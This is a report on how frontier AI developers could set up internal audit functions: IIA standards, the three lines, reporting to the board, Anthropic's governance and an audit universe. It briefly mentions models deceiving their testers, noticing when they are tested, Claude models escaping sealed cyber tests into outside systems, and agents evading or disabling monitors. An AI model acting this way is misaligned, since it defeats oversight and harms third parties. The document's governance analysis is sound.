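# Internal Audit Functions at Frontier AI Developers

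## What is internal audit, and why has it been proposed for AI developers?

Internal audit is a unit inside an organisation that evaluates the organisation's risk management, controls and governance, and reports to the board of directors rather than to the managers whose work it evaluates. Gomez, Buick and colleagues trace the discipline to the 1930s in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), and note that it is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public institutions. European Union law requires banks to have an internal audit function. Since 2023, AI governance researchers have argued that frontier AI developers should have one too, and that it should cover safety. These developers train general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, and the researchers usually have OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in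 mind.

### Two meanings of one term

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, sets the standards for internal auditing. The current standards, as quoted in the IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024), define internal auditing as an independent and objective assurance and advisory service that helps an organisation reach its objectives by systematically evaluating its governance, risk management and control processes. A control is any action that management, the board or others take to manage a risk, such as requiring sign-off before an AI developer releases a model. Assurance is a statement, measured against set criteria, that gives other people more confidence about how an organisation's governance, risk management and controls work. Auditors may also give advice, provided they do not take on management's responsibilities. The internal audit function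 is the person or group that provides assurance and advice, and the standards call its head the chief audit executive (CAE).

Outside corporate governance, people use "internal audit" more loosely, for any audit that a company's own staff perform. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, use the term this way in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). They describe a procedure in which a dedicated team of employees examines an AI product during development and before launch. The team works with the product's engineers and managers, compares the product with the company's declared AI principles, and produces documents at each stage that together make up an audit report. The findings can contribute to a decision to abandon the product. They argue that employees have an advantage because they can inspect the training data and intermediate versions of the model, while an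 outside auditor may be able to see only its outputs.

This is a useful check, but it is not an internal audit function. It covers one product, measures it against principles that critics call vague (as Raji and colleagues acknowledge), and informs the people who decide about that product. An internal audit function could audit the Raji team itself, checking whether the team examines every product it should, whether it gets enough time, and whether its work has ever stopped a launch.

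Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI made the fullest case for the proposal in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023) and its later journal version, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). He separates the two meanings of internal audit by scope, purpose and position. An internal audit function covers the company's risk management, exists to give the board assurance, and is organisationally independent of senior management. An in-house audit in the loose sense may have none of these features. For instance, employees might look for ways to misuse an unreleased model and report to the head of research. Schuett also points to another definition, by Birhane and colleagues, which depends on whether the auditor has a contract with the company. Under that definition, METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous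 capabilities, would count as an internal auditor.

Internal audit also differs from several checks that companies buy from outsiders or run on their models. In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines whether the company's financial statements follow a recognised accounting standard. A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, as in METR's trials of models on realistic autonomous tasks. In red teaming, people attack a model or a company's defences to find weaknesses. Internal auditors may use the results of all of these and may commission a red team of their own, but they examine whether the company chooses the right tests, interprets the results honestly and acts on them. For this reason, Schuett says that they "supervise the supervisors". He wants developers to have both internal and external auditors, and adds that external auditors usually assess a company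 at one point in time, whereas internal auditors work continuously, see more confidential material and get to know the company's norms and culture.

### The three lines, with one test carried through

The IIA's Three Lines Model is the usual way to describe who does what. The IIA revised it in 2020, renaming it from "Three Lines of Defense", and again on 8 July 2026 (*Statements of Position*). The 2026 revision keeps the core structure, according to an accounting firm's summary, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026). The first line does the work and owns the risks that come with it. The second line consists of specialists who support, monitor and challenge the first line on risk. Internal audit is the third line and gives independent assurance about both. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023), a policy paper, treats the department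 that develops and operates an AI system as the first line, the risk management department as the second and internal audit as the third.

Suppose a developer has trained a new model. The developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level requires. The framework calls for stronger safeguards if the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The researchers who test the model for this are the first line. They give it a few hundred expert-written questions and tasks, and its score falls below the framework's threshold.

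The risk team, as the second line, then challenges the result. It asks whether the researchers tried hard enough to draw out the capability, whether the model would have scored higher with web search, and whether the questions resemble the steps at which amateurs fail. The researchers repeat the test with better tools, and the score rises but stays under the threshold. The risk team accepts the result, and the executives release the model.

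Internal auditors would take the safety framework as their criterion and look for gaps between it and what people did, which the IIA's glossary calls findings. They would not normally judge whether the model is dangerous. They might discover that the framework requires a test of the final model, but the researchers tested a version three weeks older. They might also discover that the risk team received the results two days before a launch the company had already announced, or that nobody recorded the risk team's objections at the previous four releases. Each of these problems matters even if the test score was right, because the company will use the same process for its next model. The auditors can tell the board how far to rely on a report that a model is "below the threshold".

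In practice, developers divide these roles less neatly than in the example. Schuett observes that the people who build a model often also evaluate it during training, although a separate team may test it again before deployment with prompts the builders have not seen. Without such a team, there is no second line for that test, and the auditors would be the first people in the company to question the result. Schuett also cites critics of the three lines model in other industries and reports that companies which implement it badly end up with blurred responsibilities and poorly coordinated checks, but he still regards it as a sound way to assign the work.

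### Why a part-time board wants its own source

A board of directors sets a company's strategic priorities, has legal responsibility for overseeing its risks and can replace its chief executive. Yet its non-executive members work part-time, and most of what they know about the company comes from the executives they oversee. Schuett describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which the executives (the agents) know far more than the board (the principal). Executives also have reasons to slant what they report. His 2023 paper gives the example of a head of research who plays down a new model's risks because they stand to gain from its deployment. The board can be misinformed even if no one lies, because executives may report what they think directors want to hear.

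The directors might see the bioweapon test as one line on a slide, and they couldn't tell from it whether the test was careful or hurried. They could question the executives, but the executives would be describing their own work. They could hire an outside evaluator, but the evaluator would see only what the company chose to show, and only until the contract ended. A permanent internal unit with its own access to information and a direct line to the board fills this gap. Schuett describes a division of labour between two officers. The chief risk officer, who is in charge of risk management, tells the board how large the risks are. The chief audit executive tells the board how far it can trust that account, for instance by reporting flaws in the method behind it.

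Directors of AI developers particularly need such information because some of them have the final say on certain safety decisions. Schuett noted in 2024 that OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, allowed the board to overrule management on certain decisions, and that Anthropic's equivalent required board approval for any update. He also recalled that OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and that several directors then had to resign. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld information from them. Schuett says it is hard to tell what an internal audit function would have changed, since many details were not public. The episode illustrates how important the information a board lacks can be, but it is weak evidence for any particular remedy. The whole argument also assumes that directors want to hear bad news and have the power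 to act on it.

### Schuett's case for AI developers

The 2023 paper was a preprint about "AGI labs", by which Schuett meant organisations with the stated goal of building artificial general intelligence, or AI systems that match or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. It claimed four benefits for internal audit and included a blueprint for setting up a team. It also cited a survey by Schuett and co-authors of 51 experts from such labs, universities and civil society, 86% of whom agreed or strongly agreed that AGI labs should have an internal audit team. This shows that the idea was uncontroversial among people who think about AI governance, but it is little evidence of whether internal audit works.

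The journal version, in *Risk Analysis*, speaks of frontier AI developers instead. It leaves out the blueprint and starts from five governance problems.

- **Unexpected capabilities.** A model's general performance improves fairly smoothly with more data, parameters and computing power, but particular abilities can appear suddenly, and developers may discover some of them long after release. (Schuett notes that other researchers dispute how sudden this is.) Users can also add abilities, by training the model further or connecting it to tools.
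- **Deployment safety.** Nobody can yet control a model's behaviour reliably. Users get around safeguards with cleverly worded prompts or remove them with further training, and the ability that writes a professional email also writes a phishing message.
- **Proliferation.** Models spread through paid access, through imitation (others often reproduce a popular model within one or two years), through open release and through theft.
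- **Risk assessment.** Many of the risks have no precedent, so there is little historical data and developers have to rely on forecasts. Their methods look much less sophisticated than those of the nuclear and aviation industries, and the tests would become less reliable still if models learned to recognise when someone was testing them.
- **Risk governance.** Developers mostly do not follow established practice. On the public information available to Schuett they seemed to lack a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an implementation of the three lines, as well as internal audit itself.

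Internal audit would help with some of these problems much more than others. An auditor can find out whether the company looks for new abilities in a sensible way, whether its safeguards work as described and whether it guards its models against theft, but cannot stop abilities from emerging, make a model obey or prevent a competitor from reproducing it. The proposal is strongest on the problems of risk assessment and risk governance, which reinforce each other. If the methods for measuring a risk are immature, some of them will be wrong, and a company needs someone whose job is to find out which. Schuett makes this connection when he calls the lack of anyone to evaluate risk management a major shortcoming in light of the risk assessment problem.

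The journal version claims three benefits. The first is that internal audit could identify ineffective risk management practices. Schuett's main example is model evaluation, which can mislead in at least four ways. The developer may never test for some capability. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use. Researchers under pressure to release may, consciously or not, play down a worrying result. Most tests also record only behaviour, so a model able to deceive its testers could pass them. Auditors could examine how the company decides what to test and compare its choices with those of other developers, try to predict later results from earlier ones, and attend the discussions where researchers interpret results. With enough technical skill, they could test for deception themselves. They could also check security measures and whether the company keeps to its safety framework. Under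 the frameworks Schuett examined, inadequate safeguards meant a pause in development or deployment. Because a pause is extremely costly, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate.

One of these suggestions fits poorly with the definition of internal audit. Schuett wants auditors to challenge biased readings of test results as colleagues discuss them. That is the risk team's job, and auditors who did it would later have to judge a decision they had helped shape. They would do better to watch the discussion and report on how people handled the results.

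Internal audit would also give the board a more accurate view of the level of risk and of how well the company manages it, and it could be a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett imagines an engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power. A research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer has more reason to trust internal auditors because they do not answer to the research lead. The auditors can take the matter to the board, and because they work inside the company, the engineer does not have to disclose sensitive technical details to outsiders. Schuett concedes that this is not a typical role for internal auditors.

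The preprint listed another benefit, that an internal audit team would make a developer look more responsible to business partners and regulators. The journal version moves this point to the closing remarks, with a footnote on an old concern that being seen to undergo an audit can matter more to an organisation's legitimacy than what the audit finds. Schuett also describes limitations, including friction and capture by senior management, but does not think they outweigh the benefits.

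The journal version explicitly excludes how a developer should set up the function and what its staff would do from day to day. Gomez and colleagues, writing for the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact in London, took up that question in December 2025. By then the case for internal audit had changed, because recent models had crossed developers' own thresholds for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, triggering stronger safeguards. Once a model has a dangerous capability, safety depends on filters, access restrictions, monitoring and the people who run them, rather than on tests showing that the model lacks the capability. Internal auditors in other industries routinely examine such controls.

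The other change was regulatory. Schuett had written that the EU's AI Act contained no rules on internal audit but that the code of practice to accompany it might. Commitment 8 of the finished code requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing whether their processes for managing systemic risk are adequate, and to have the results reported to the board or an equivalent body. The code does not specify who should do the assessment, but an internal audit function could.

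Gomez and colleagues identify four choices in designing an internal audit function: which risks it covers (those from the models, the surrounding systems or the company's governance), who does the work (employees, outside specialists or a mixture), how often they audit, and what information they may see. The analysis draws on professional standards and published research, not on a trial inside a developer. Gomez and colleagues expect each company to choose differently and to revise its choices as its models become more capable.

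## To whom does internal audit answer, and what keeps it independent?

Internal auditors who learn that researchers tested an outdated version of a model can help the board only if they can report it without risking their budget or their jobs. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) contain the profession's rules for making that possible. Auditors have had to conform to them since 9 January 2025, according to IIA UK.

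The IIA can tell auditors what they "must" do, but it has no power over a company's directors or executives, so the governance part of its Standards lists "essential conditions" that the board and senior management need to meet for internal audit to work. The CAE must discuss these with both. If they reject a condition, the CAE must explain, with examples, how its absence could harm the function. The parties may then agree that they can do without the condition and record what will compensate for it. A CAE who does not accept their reasons may conclude that the function cannot conform to the Standards, and should document this for an outside assessor. Most of the conditions below are therefore voluntary for an AI developer's board, unless a law or regulator imposes them.

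### The two reporting lines, item by item

The CAE reports to the board on the substance of the job (functionally) and to an executive on day-to-day matters (administratively). Standard 1100 of an earlier edition called this a "dual-reporting relationship". According to *Standards Update Mapping new to old*, Principles 2 and 7 now cover this. The table shows how the current edition divides the decisions.

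| Matter | The board | Senior management | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charter, including mandate and scope | Approves | Gives its expectations | 6.1, 6.2 |
| Audit plan | Approves | Explains its view of strategy and risks | 6.3, 8.1 |
| Budget and resource plan | Approves | Works with the board to provide enough | 6.3, 8.2 |
| Access to records, staff and premises | Works with management to secure it | Works with the board to secure it | 6.3 |
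| Appointment and dismissal of the CAE | Authorises | Gives input | 7.1 |
| Appraisal and pay of the CAE | Gives input | Handles both, after asking the board | 7.1, 7.2 |
| Expenses of the CAE | Approves the charter, which should describe the process | Follows that process | 6.2 |
| Outside quality assessment | Approves the plan and receives the full results from the assessor | Helps decide scope and frequency | 8.4 |

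The weakest protection is over the CAE's pay. Under Standard 7.1, the board only advises senior management on it, so the people whose work the CAE criticises normally decide the CAE's next rise. The Standards do not prevent a board from setting the pay itself. Expenses are a smaller matter, and the IIA leaves open who approves them, but an executive who approves each trip learns where the auditors are going.

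Standard 6.3 calls for the board to meet the CAE periodically without senior management present. The IIA recommends at least one such meeting a year and regards quarterly meetings as leading practice. The CAE should tell senior management about these conversations unless, for example, they concern misconduct by an executive. A fixed timetable helps because a special request for a private meeting would signal that something was wrong.

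Unrestricted access covers the data, records, information, personnel and physical property that the mandate requires. Under Standard 7.1, managers interfere with an audit if they withhold any of these or provide information late. Delay would be the more likely problem at an AI developer, where evaluation records that arrive after a launch can no longer affect it. If the CAE and senior management disagree over an audit's scope or findings in a way that could hamper the auditors, Standard 8.1 requires the CAE to give the board the facts so it can decide whether to intervene.

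### Objectivity, and who checks the auditors

The IIA distinguishes the independence of the function from the objectivity of the individual auditor. An independent function can still assign an auditor who is not objective. Standard 2.2 bars auditors from assessing specific activities they used to be responsible for, and the IIA presumes that an auditor lacks objectivity about anything they were responsible for in the previous 12 months.

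Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a researcher who moved from the biological-weapons evaluation team to internal audit could not audit that team's work for twelve months, or about three releases. The rule covers only the activities the person was responsible for, so the same researcher could immediately audit, say, the protection of model weights (the files that contain the trained model). But few people understand dangerous-capability tests well enough to audit them, and many of those who do will have come from the teams that run them.

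Standard 2.3 requires auditors to disclose any impairment to their objectivity to the CAE or a supervisor. The CAE then discusses it with the managers concerned, the board or senior management, and may reassign the auditor, reschedule the work, adjust its scope or bring in an outside firm. If an impairment is discovered after the audit and casts doubt on the results, the CAE must discuss it with the people the results affect. A CAE whose own objectivity is in doubt must tell the board. Standard 7.1 also requires the CAE to confirm to the board every year that the function is independent and to report any incident that may have compromised its independence.

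The CAE may also take on other jobs. The IIA's examples are a new regulation that requires controls quickly and a company too small to afford a separate compliance function, and both could easily describe an AI developer facing its first safety laws. If the CAE took on compliance temporarily, an independent third party would have to provide assurance over compliance during that period and for 12 months afterwards.

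Personal financial interests are harder to deal with. The IIA mentions investments among the ties that can create a conflict of interest, and warns against basing auditors' pay mainly on the opinions of the managers they audit or on the number of findings. Its guidance on this does not discuss companies that pay staff partly in shares. Auditors paid this way would, like other employees with shares, gain from the launch they were examining. A developer could pay them only in cash, but that would make the job less attractive to the specialists it needs.

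Standard 8.4 requires a qualified and independent assessor to review the internal audit function at least once every five years. At least one member of the assessment team must hold the IIA's Certified Internal Auditor qualification. The company may instead assess itself and have an independent assessor validate the result. Assessors from another department or a parent company do not count as independent. Two companies cannot review each other, but a rotation among three or more in the same industry may qualify. In principle, three AI developers could assess one another's audit functions if they were willing to reveal their weaknesses to competitors.

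The five-year interval between assessments is about as long as Anthropic, founded in 2021, has existed. The IIA suggests earlier assessments after changes such as new leadership, new audit methods or high staff turnover, and an AI developer is likely to go through at least one of these most years. A board that took the assessment seriously would probably want the first one within a year or two, while a badly designed function would still be easy to fix.

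### How independence fails on a correct chart

Even when a company adopts all of these arrangements, its auditors can learn to avoid trouble. Schuett's literature review lists five papers from 2010 to 2023 on how hard it is for internal auditors to become or stay independent of senior management, including Roussy (2013) and Guénin-Paracini and colleagues (2015). The IIA's examples of impairment show where the pressure on auditors can come from.

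The IIA regards a budget cut as an impairment if it leaves the function unable to do what its charter requires. A flat budget can also leave the function short of resources, but this is harder to notice. Gomez and colleagues estimate that the computing power used for training grows by a factor of four to five each year, and an audit team of constant size would each quarter cover less of a company growing at that pace. An underfunded team will also tend to audit documents and committees, because governance reviews are comparatively cheap, while auditing the models themselves requires scarce specialists, secure access and repeated testing. Standard 8.2 requires the CAE to tell the board the consequences of a shortage of resources, but a CAE who wants to avoid conflict can describe the smaller plan as sufficient.

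The IIA's guidance on Standard 6.1 allows the charter to restrict internal audit to part of the organisation or to a subject such as financial statements. An AI developer's internal audit function could therefore conform to the Standards, report directly to the board and meet it privately every quarter without ever examining a safety test. If managers try to narrow a scope the board has already approved, the IIA treats this as a possible impairment of independence, but it does not object in this way to a scope that was narrow from the beginning. For safety, the wording of the charter matters at least as much as the reporting line.

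A CAE who hopes to become chief operating officer has a reason to please the executives they audit, who will have a say in the promotion. Standard 2.2 forbids auditors to let their own interests influence them unduly, but its 12-month presumption covers only jobs they have already held, so a CAE can audit a department one month and run it the next. The effect may be slight, such as a softer adjective in a report or an awkward audit postponed until after a launch, and the CAE may not be aware of it. A board could appoint a CAE only on condition that they not take an executive post for some years after leaving. This would deter candidates who see internal audit as a step in a management career, but it would remove a motive that reporting lines don't address.

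The Institute of Internal Auditors gives reporting to the chief financial officer (CFO) as an example of a bad administrative reporting line. A chief audit executive (CAE) who reports to the CFO and audits the treasury, which the CFO runs, is judging the work of the person who handles their appraisal. This conflict can exist even when the board approves the audit plan and meets the CAE in private. Because it affects only some audits, it may go unnoticed until one of them comes up.

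Auditors can also lose their independence simply by getting to know the company. Schuett counts their knowledge of its norms and culture as an advantage over outsiders, but Standard 2.1 warns of familiarity bias, in which assumptions from past experience weaken an auditor's scepticism. After some years at a company, auditors recognise implausible explanations, but they have also grown used to the excuses that everyone accepts.

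### Which body is "the board" at an AI developer?

By "board", the IIA means the body at the top of an organisation's governance, which may be called a board of directors or of trustees, or may be an audit committee. If a company has several governing bodies, "board" means whichever body or bodies can give internal audit its authority. If it has none, "board" can mean the head of the organisation. Auditors at a start-up without a working board could therefore report to its founder and still be reporting to the board in the IIA's sense, although Standard 7.1 would require the chief audit executive to document how that structure limits their independence.

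Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so its internal audit answers to Alphabet's board, which must divide its attention between audits of one laboratory's safety tests and everything else the group does. Anthropic's case is more complicated, and its plans were still open to change on 17 November 2026, when it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) ahead of a stock-market listing. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust will elect and remove a majority of the directors. The board of directors would still approve an audit charter. The trust does not manage daily operations, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust's disclosed powers do not include dismissing the chief executive directly.

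The board's ability to protect the CAE still depends on who has the votes to elect directors. Suppose the auditors report that the chief executive released a model without a required approval, the founders want the CAE dismissed, and the directors refuse. If the founders elect every director, they can replace those who refused. If a trust elects most of them, the directors have some protection, provided the trustees are independent and know what happened. At Anthropic, that protection may be weaker than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

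The trustees also need some of the auditors' information for their own decisions. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes a rule in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if the company wants to proceed mainly on the argument that its systems add relatively little to the risk that other AI systems already pose. Like part-time directors, the trustees would then be judging an account written by the people who want to proceed. Because the IIA allows for more than one governing body, the charter could entitle the trustees to read any audit that bears on such a decision. A right to every audit report would be riskier, because directors might begin to treat the CAE as the trust's informant and executives would have another reason to be guarded.

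Standard 6.3 calls for the CAE to meet the board without senior management present. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, also chairs its board, so a meeting of the full board would not qualify. The CAE would have to meet the non-executive directors alone, perhaps under the lead independent director, who is Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

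### Which committee, and which executive?

Internal audit typically reports to the board's audit committee, as Schuett notes. The committee is used to dealing with auditors and can defend their budget, but its members may not see why it matters that a capability test ran without web search. A safety committee, such as the one Anthropic's board has set up, should understand such details better. But the auditors would also examine the safety committee itself, since Gomez and colleagues include safety committees and board oversight among the subjects of a governance-level audit. If safety audits went only to the safety committee, its members would receive the reports on their own performance and could decide whether anyone else read them.

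One solution is to leave the charter, plan, budget and appointment of the CAE with the audit committee, and to send full safety audits to the audit and safety committees at the same time. The CAE would meet privately with each committee, and findings about the safety committee would go to the audit committee or the full board. Dividing the function between the committees would be worse, because each might assume the other had approved enough money for safety work.

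Choosing an administrative superior for internal audit is more awkward. A head of research should not approve the expenses of people who audit the research department's tests. The chief risk officer runs the second line, which internal audit also examines. The chief financial officer has little to do with safety tests but, as Sharma points out, may see the quarter's results suffer when a launch is delayed. A general counsel's duty to limit the company's legal exposure can conflict with recording its failures.

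That leaves the chief executive, whom the IIA prefers as leading practice, although it accepts another senior officer if there are suitable safeguards. Reporting to the chief executive gives the CAE the standing to challenge other executives. But at Anthropic, according to Sharma, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans may go ahead. Auditors who examined that process would be examining their own administrative superior. The IIA considers it a conflict to audit a department run by one's superior, but it explicitly exempts the chief executive, presumably because every department ultimately reports to the chief executive. The exemption is reasonable when the chief executive supervises other people's decisions, but much less so when the chief executive personally makes the decision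 under audit.

An AI developer could keep the chief executive as the CAE's administrative superior, but with almost no power over the CAE. The audit committee would set the CAE's pay and appraise their performance, and its chair would approve their expenses. An outside firm could supervise audits of decisions the chief executive made personally and report directly to the committee. The IIA already requires this kind of outside assurance for areas the CAE manages. The chief executive would still provide offices, personnel systems and a seat at management meetings. The committee's chair would become the CAE's real superior, and would need to give the role far more time than a few board meetings a year.

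## What would internal auditors examine at an AI developer?

An audit charter sets out what internal auditors may examine, and the audit plan sets out what they will examine in a particular year. The plan is a list of engagements (single audit assignments, each with its own scope, tests and report) that the CAE proposes and the board approves. No team has time to audit everything, so the CAE has to choose. Standard 9.4 calls for a plan based on an assessment of the company's risks, repeated at least once a year. This risk-based planning directs the auditors' time to the areas where the most risk remains after the company has taken its own precautions.

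### How a plan comes together

The IIA's *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan*, a July 2025 practice guide, describes the stages of audit planning. The CAE first learns the company's goals and how it works by reading the strategic plan, board minutes and earlier reviews, and by talking to directors, executives, risk staff and the people who do the work. Informal conversations help too, because employees may raise concerns that they wouldn't mention in a formal meeting. At an AI developer, the CAE would also want the training and release schedule, the safety framework and a list of the company's public promises about safety.

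The CAE then lists everything the auditors could examine. This list, the audit universe, is made up of auditable units, which may be teams, processes, systems, projects or suppliers whose contracts allow an audit. The guide mentions comparing the list with personnel records to find omissions. This would be worth doing often at a company that keeps creating new teams.

However, an organisation chart won't show dangers that fall between departments. Gomez and colleagues suggest starting from a harm and working backwards. In their example, the harm is a catastrophic cyberattack carried out with the developer's model. The auditors trace the routes by which this could happen, break each route into steps, and mark where a control could interrupt it. This produces five auditable units: the evaluation that should detect the model's hacking ability, the classifier that should filter out dangerous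 answers, the monitoring that should detect misuse, the team that responds to incidents, and the decision to release the model. A unit that lies on the routes to several harms, as incident response does, deserves more attention.

Next, the auditors rate each unit by the impact and likelihood of something going wrong. They distinguish inherent risk, which exists before anyone takes precautions, from residual risk, which remains afterwards. The IIA points out that managers think mostly about residual risk. Their estimates therefore assume that the precautions work, which the auditors must check. For the same reason, the CAE may rely on the company's own risk register only after concluding that the company manages risk effectively. A new audit function at an AI developer could not yet have concluded this, so it would have to assess the risks itself in its first year.

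The guide's sample rating scale would not suit an AI developer. It measures impact by regulatory penalties, disruption to operations and financial loss, and its top financial grade starts at $25 million. A large developer could lose that much through a short launch delay, which would score as high as the theft of its most capable model. All three criteria also measure harm to the company, whereas the worst outcomes in a safety framework are harms to other people. The guide invites companies to write their own criteria, and an AI developer would need to reserve the top grades for large-scale harm to outsiders. The guide also advises weighting impact more heavily than likelihood, which suits risks that are unlikely but very severe.

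After estimating how many hours the team has, the CAE discusses a draft audit plan with senior managers and then takes it to the board. Executives may have good reasons to move an engagement, for example if they are about to replace the system. They could also use these discussions to delay an awkward audit until after a launch. Directors can guard against this by asking what changed between the first draft and the version they received.

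The plan can change during the year, but the IIA requires the board to approve significant changes. The CAE, the board and senior management should agree in advance which changes are significant. The IIA's examples include cancelling or postponing an engagement that covers a significant risk. If something urgent happens between meetings, the CAE should tell the board immediately and get its formal approval as soon as possible.

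### An audit universe for a frontier developer

Internal auditors at an AI developer would examine payroll, tax and privacy, as they would at any other company. The developer's audit universe, meaning the full list of areas that could be audited, would also need at least nine units that bear directly on safety.

Internal auditors would likely examine dangerous-capability evaluations, including how the company chooses and conducts the tests and whether it improves its methods when it learns of a flaw. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic published a paper on 13 November 2026 arguing that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real use. An internal auditor at Anthropic could ask which of the company's pre-release tests still have this weakness, who is responsible for replacing them, and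 by when.

Release decisions form a separate unit, because executives can make a bad decision even with good test results. The auditors would look at who approved each release, what evidence they had and what became of any objections. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for cases in which the safety framework stopped or substantially changed a decision. If there are none, the company may never have come close to a threshold, or its staff may be fitting the paperwork to decisions they have already made. The auditors would have to study the closest calls to tell which.

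Compliance with the safety framework overlaps with this but also covers matters such as how often the company repeats its tests. Compliance is easy to mistake for safety, but a company can fully follow an inadequate policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, 25% for its commitment to internal audits that verify compliance with its policy, because this differs from assessing whether risks and controls are effective. The same unit could also cover promises made elsewhere. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed up to "robust internal controls" in September 2026. Internal auditors could ask management which controls it had added or strengthened as a result.

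The security of model weights needs its own audit, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. Auditors would also check that test environments are isolated. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that in 2026, Claude models got out of supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and into the systems of outside organisations. A test meant to measure a danger can therefore cause harm, and the engineers who set up test environments may not think to protect them as they would a product.

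Staff at many AI developers use new models long before customers do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber abilities that was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. Controls that begin at public release would not cover this period. Auditors would ask who may use an unreleased model, for what purposes, and which tests it must pass first.

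If the model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with access to the company's systems, internal auditors would also examine how the company monitors it. Kumari describes an October 2026 OpenAI publication on testing monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable the monitors. Auditors could check whether the monitors cover every agent in the company and who selected the test incidents.

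The audit universe should also include incident escalation, because monitoring only helps if people act on what it finds. Gomez and colleagues include an invented audit finding in which the company's logs kept too little of each conversation for investigators to work out what had happened, and routine deletion had destroyed important data before the investigation began. The company would not notice this weakness during normal operations.

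The remaining unit is the accuracy of published safety reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety claims, says that how companies build, evaluate and safeguard their systems remains largely opaque to users, investors and policymakers. Before a report is published, internal auditors could trace a sample of its claims to the underlying records. The same paper argues that outside audits should also cover internal deployment, information security and safety decision-making, so external auditors would find much of this audit universe useful too.

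### Models, systems and governance

Gomez and colleagues sort such units into three levels, which they compare on three measures. Model-level audits examine what a model can do and how reliably its safeguards constrain it. System-level audits examine the model's technical and organisational surroundings, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions, what information they have, and whether oversight works.

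| Level | Cost | Friction with releases | How fast findings go stale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | High: scarce specialists, secure access, repeated tests | High: may hold up a release | Fast: new attacks and models overtake them |
| System | Medium: ordinary IT and security audit skills mostly suffice | Medium: touches critical systems, usually outside the release process | Moderately: infrastructure changes more slowly than models |
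| Governance | Low: mainly interviews and documents | Low: adds procedures and reporting | Slowly: decision rights seldom change |
| All three together | High | Medium | Slowly: one level can compensate for another |

The ratings are plausible for the model and system levels. New ways of tricking a model appear constantly, while a company replaces its logging system only occasionally. The high friction of model-level audits may be less of a problem than it looks, since many developers already accommodate outside evaluators before a release.

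The document-checking part of a governance audit is cheap. An auditor can establish within days that the right people signed a release approval. But Gomez and colleagues also want governance audits to verify that these people had the right information, so the auditor has to understand what the test results meant. This is the hardest part of the audit, and cheap governance audits often leave it out because it requires the same scarce specialists as a model-level audit.

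Its findings may also not last as long as the comparison suggests. Gomez and colleagues themselves note that Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and that such growth can create new departments and lead staff to stray from established procedures. The formal design, such as a rule that the board must approve certain releases, does last. Evidence that executives obeyed the rule last spring is a much weaker guide to what they will do in the autumn, when a competitor has just launched a better model.

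Gomez and colleagues accept that governance audits can overlook technical facts, and cite the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but its staff did not patch known vulnerabilities, and attackers exploited them. An auditor who had read only the documents could have given the company a good report. System-level audits are also limited, because they can show whether a company would detect a successful attack on a safeguard but not how often such attacks succeed.

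One remedy would be to follow a single release through all three levels. The auditors would start with the minutes of the meeting that approved it, find the summary that the executives read, compare this with the full test results, and check whether the monitoring and access restrictions described in the summary were actually in place. They would need specialists for only one model. This would cost more than an ordinary governance audit, but a developer starting an audit function would do better with one such audit than with several reviews of committee minutes.

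### How often to audit, when models keep changing

The CAE has to decide how often to revise the audit plan and how often to return to each unit. Revising the plan takes little beyond the CAE's own time, and the IIA suggests that a company in a fast-changing environment may need to do it every six months, every quarter or even every month. Cyber misuse shows why a yearly revision would be too slow. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that involved its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the work (Gomez et al.). A plan approved in September would have been based on an outdated view of the threat.

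The IIA gives an example schedule in which auditors examine high-risk units at least annually or every 12 to 18 months, moderate-risk units every 19 to 24 months, and low-risk units every 25 to 36 months or not at all. Developers release major models only months apart, so even with yearly audits, several releases would go out between one audit and the next. An audit of the testing process would stay relevant longer than an audit of any one model, but evaluation methods are changing too. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them.

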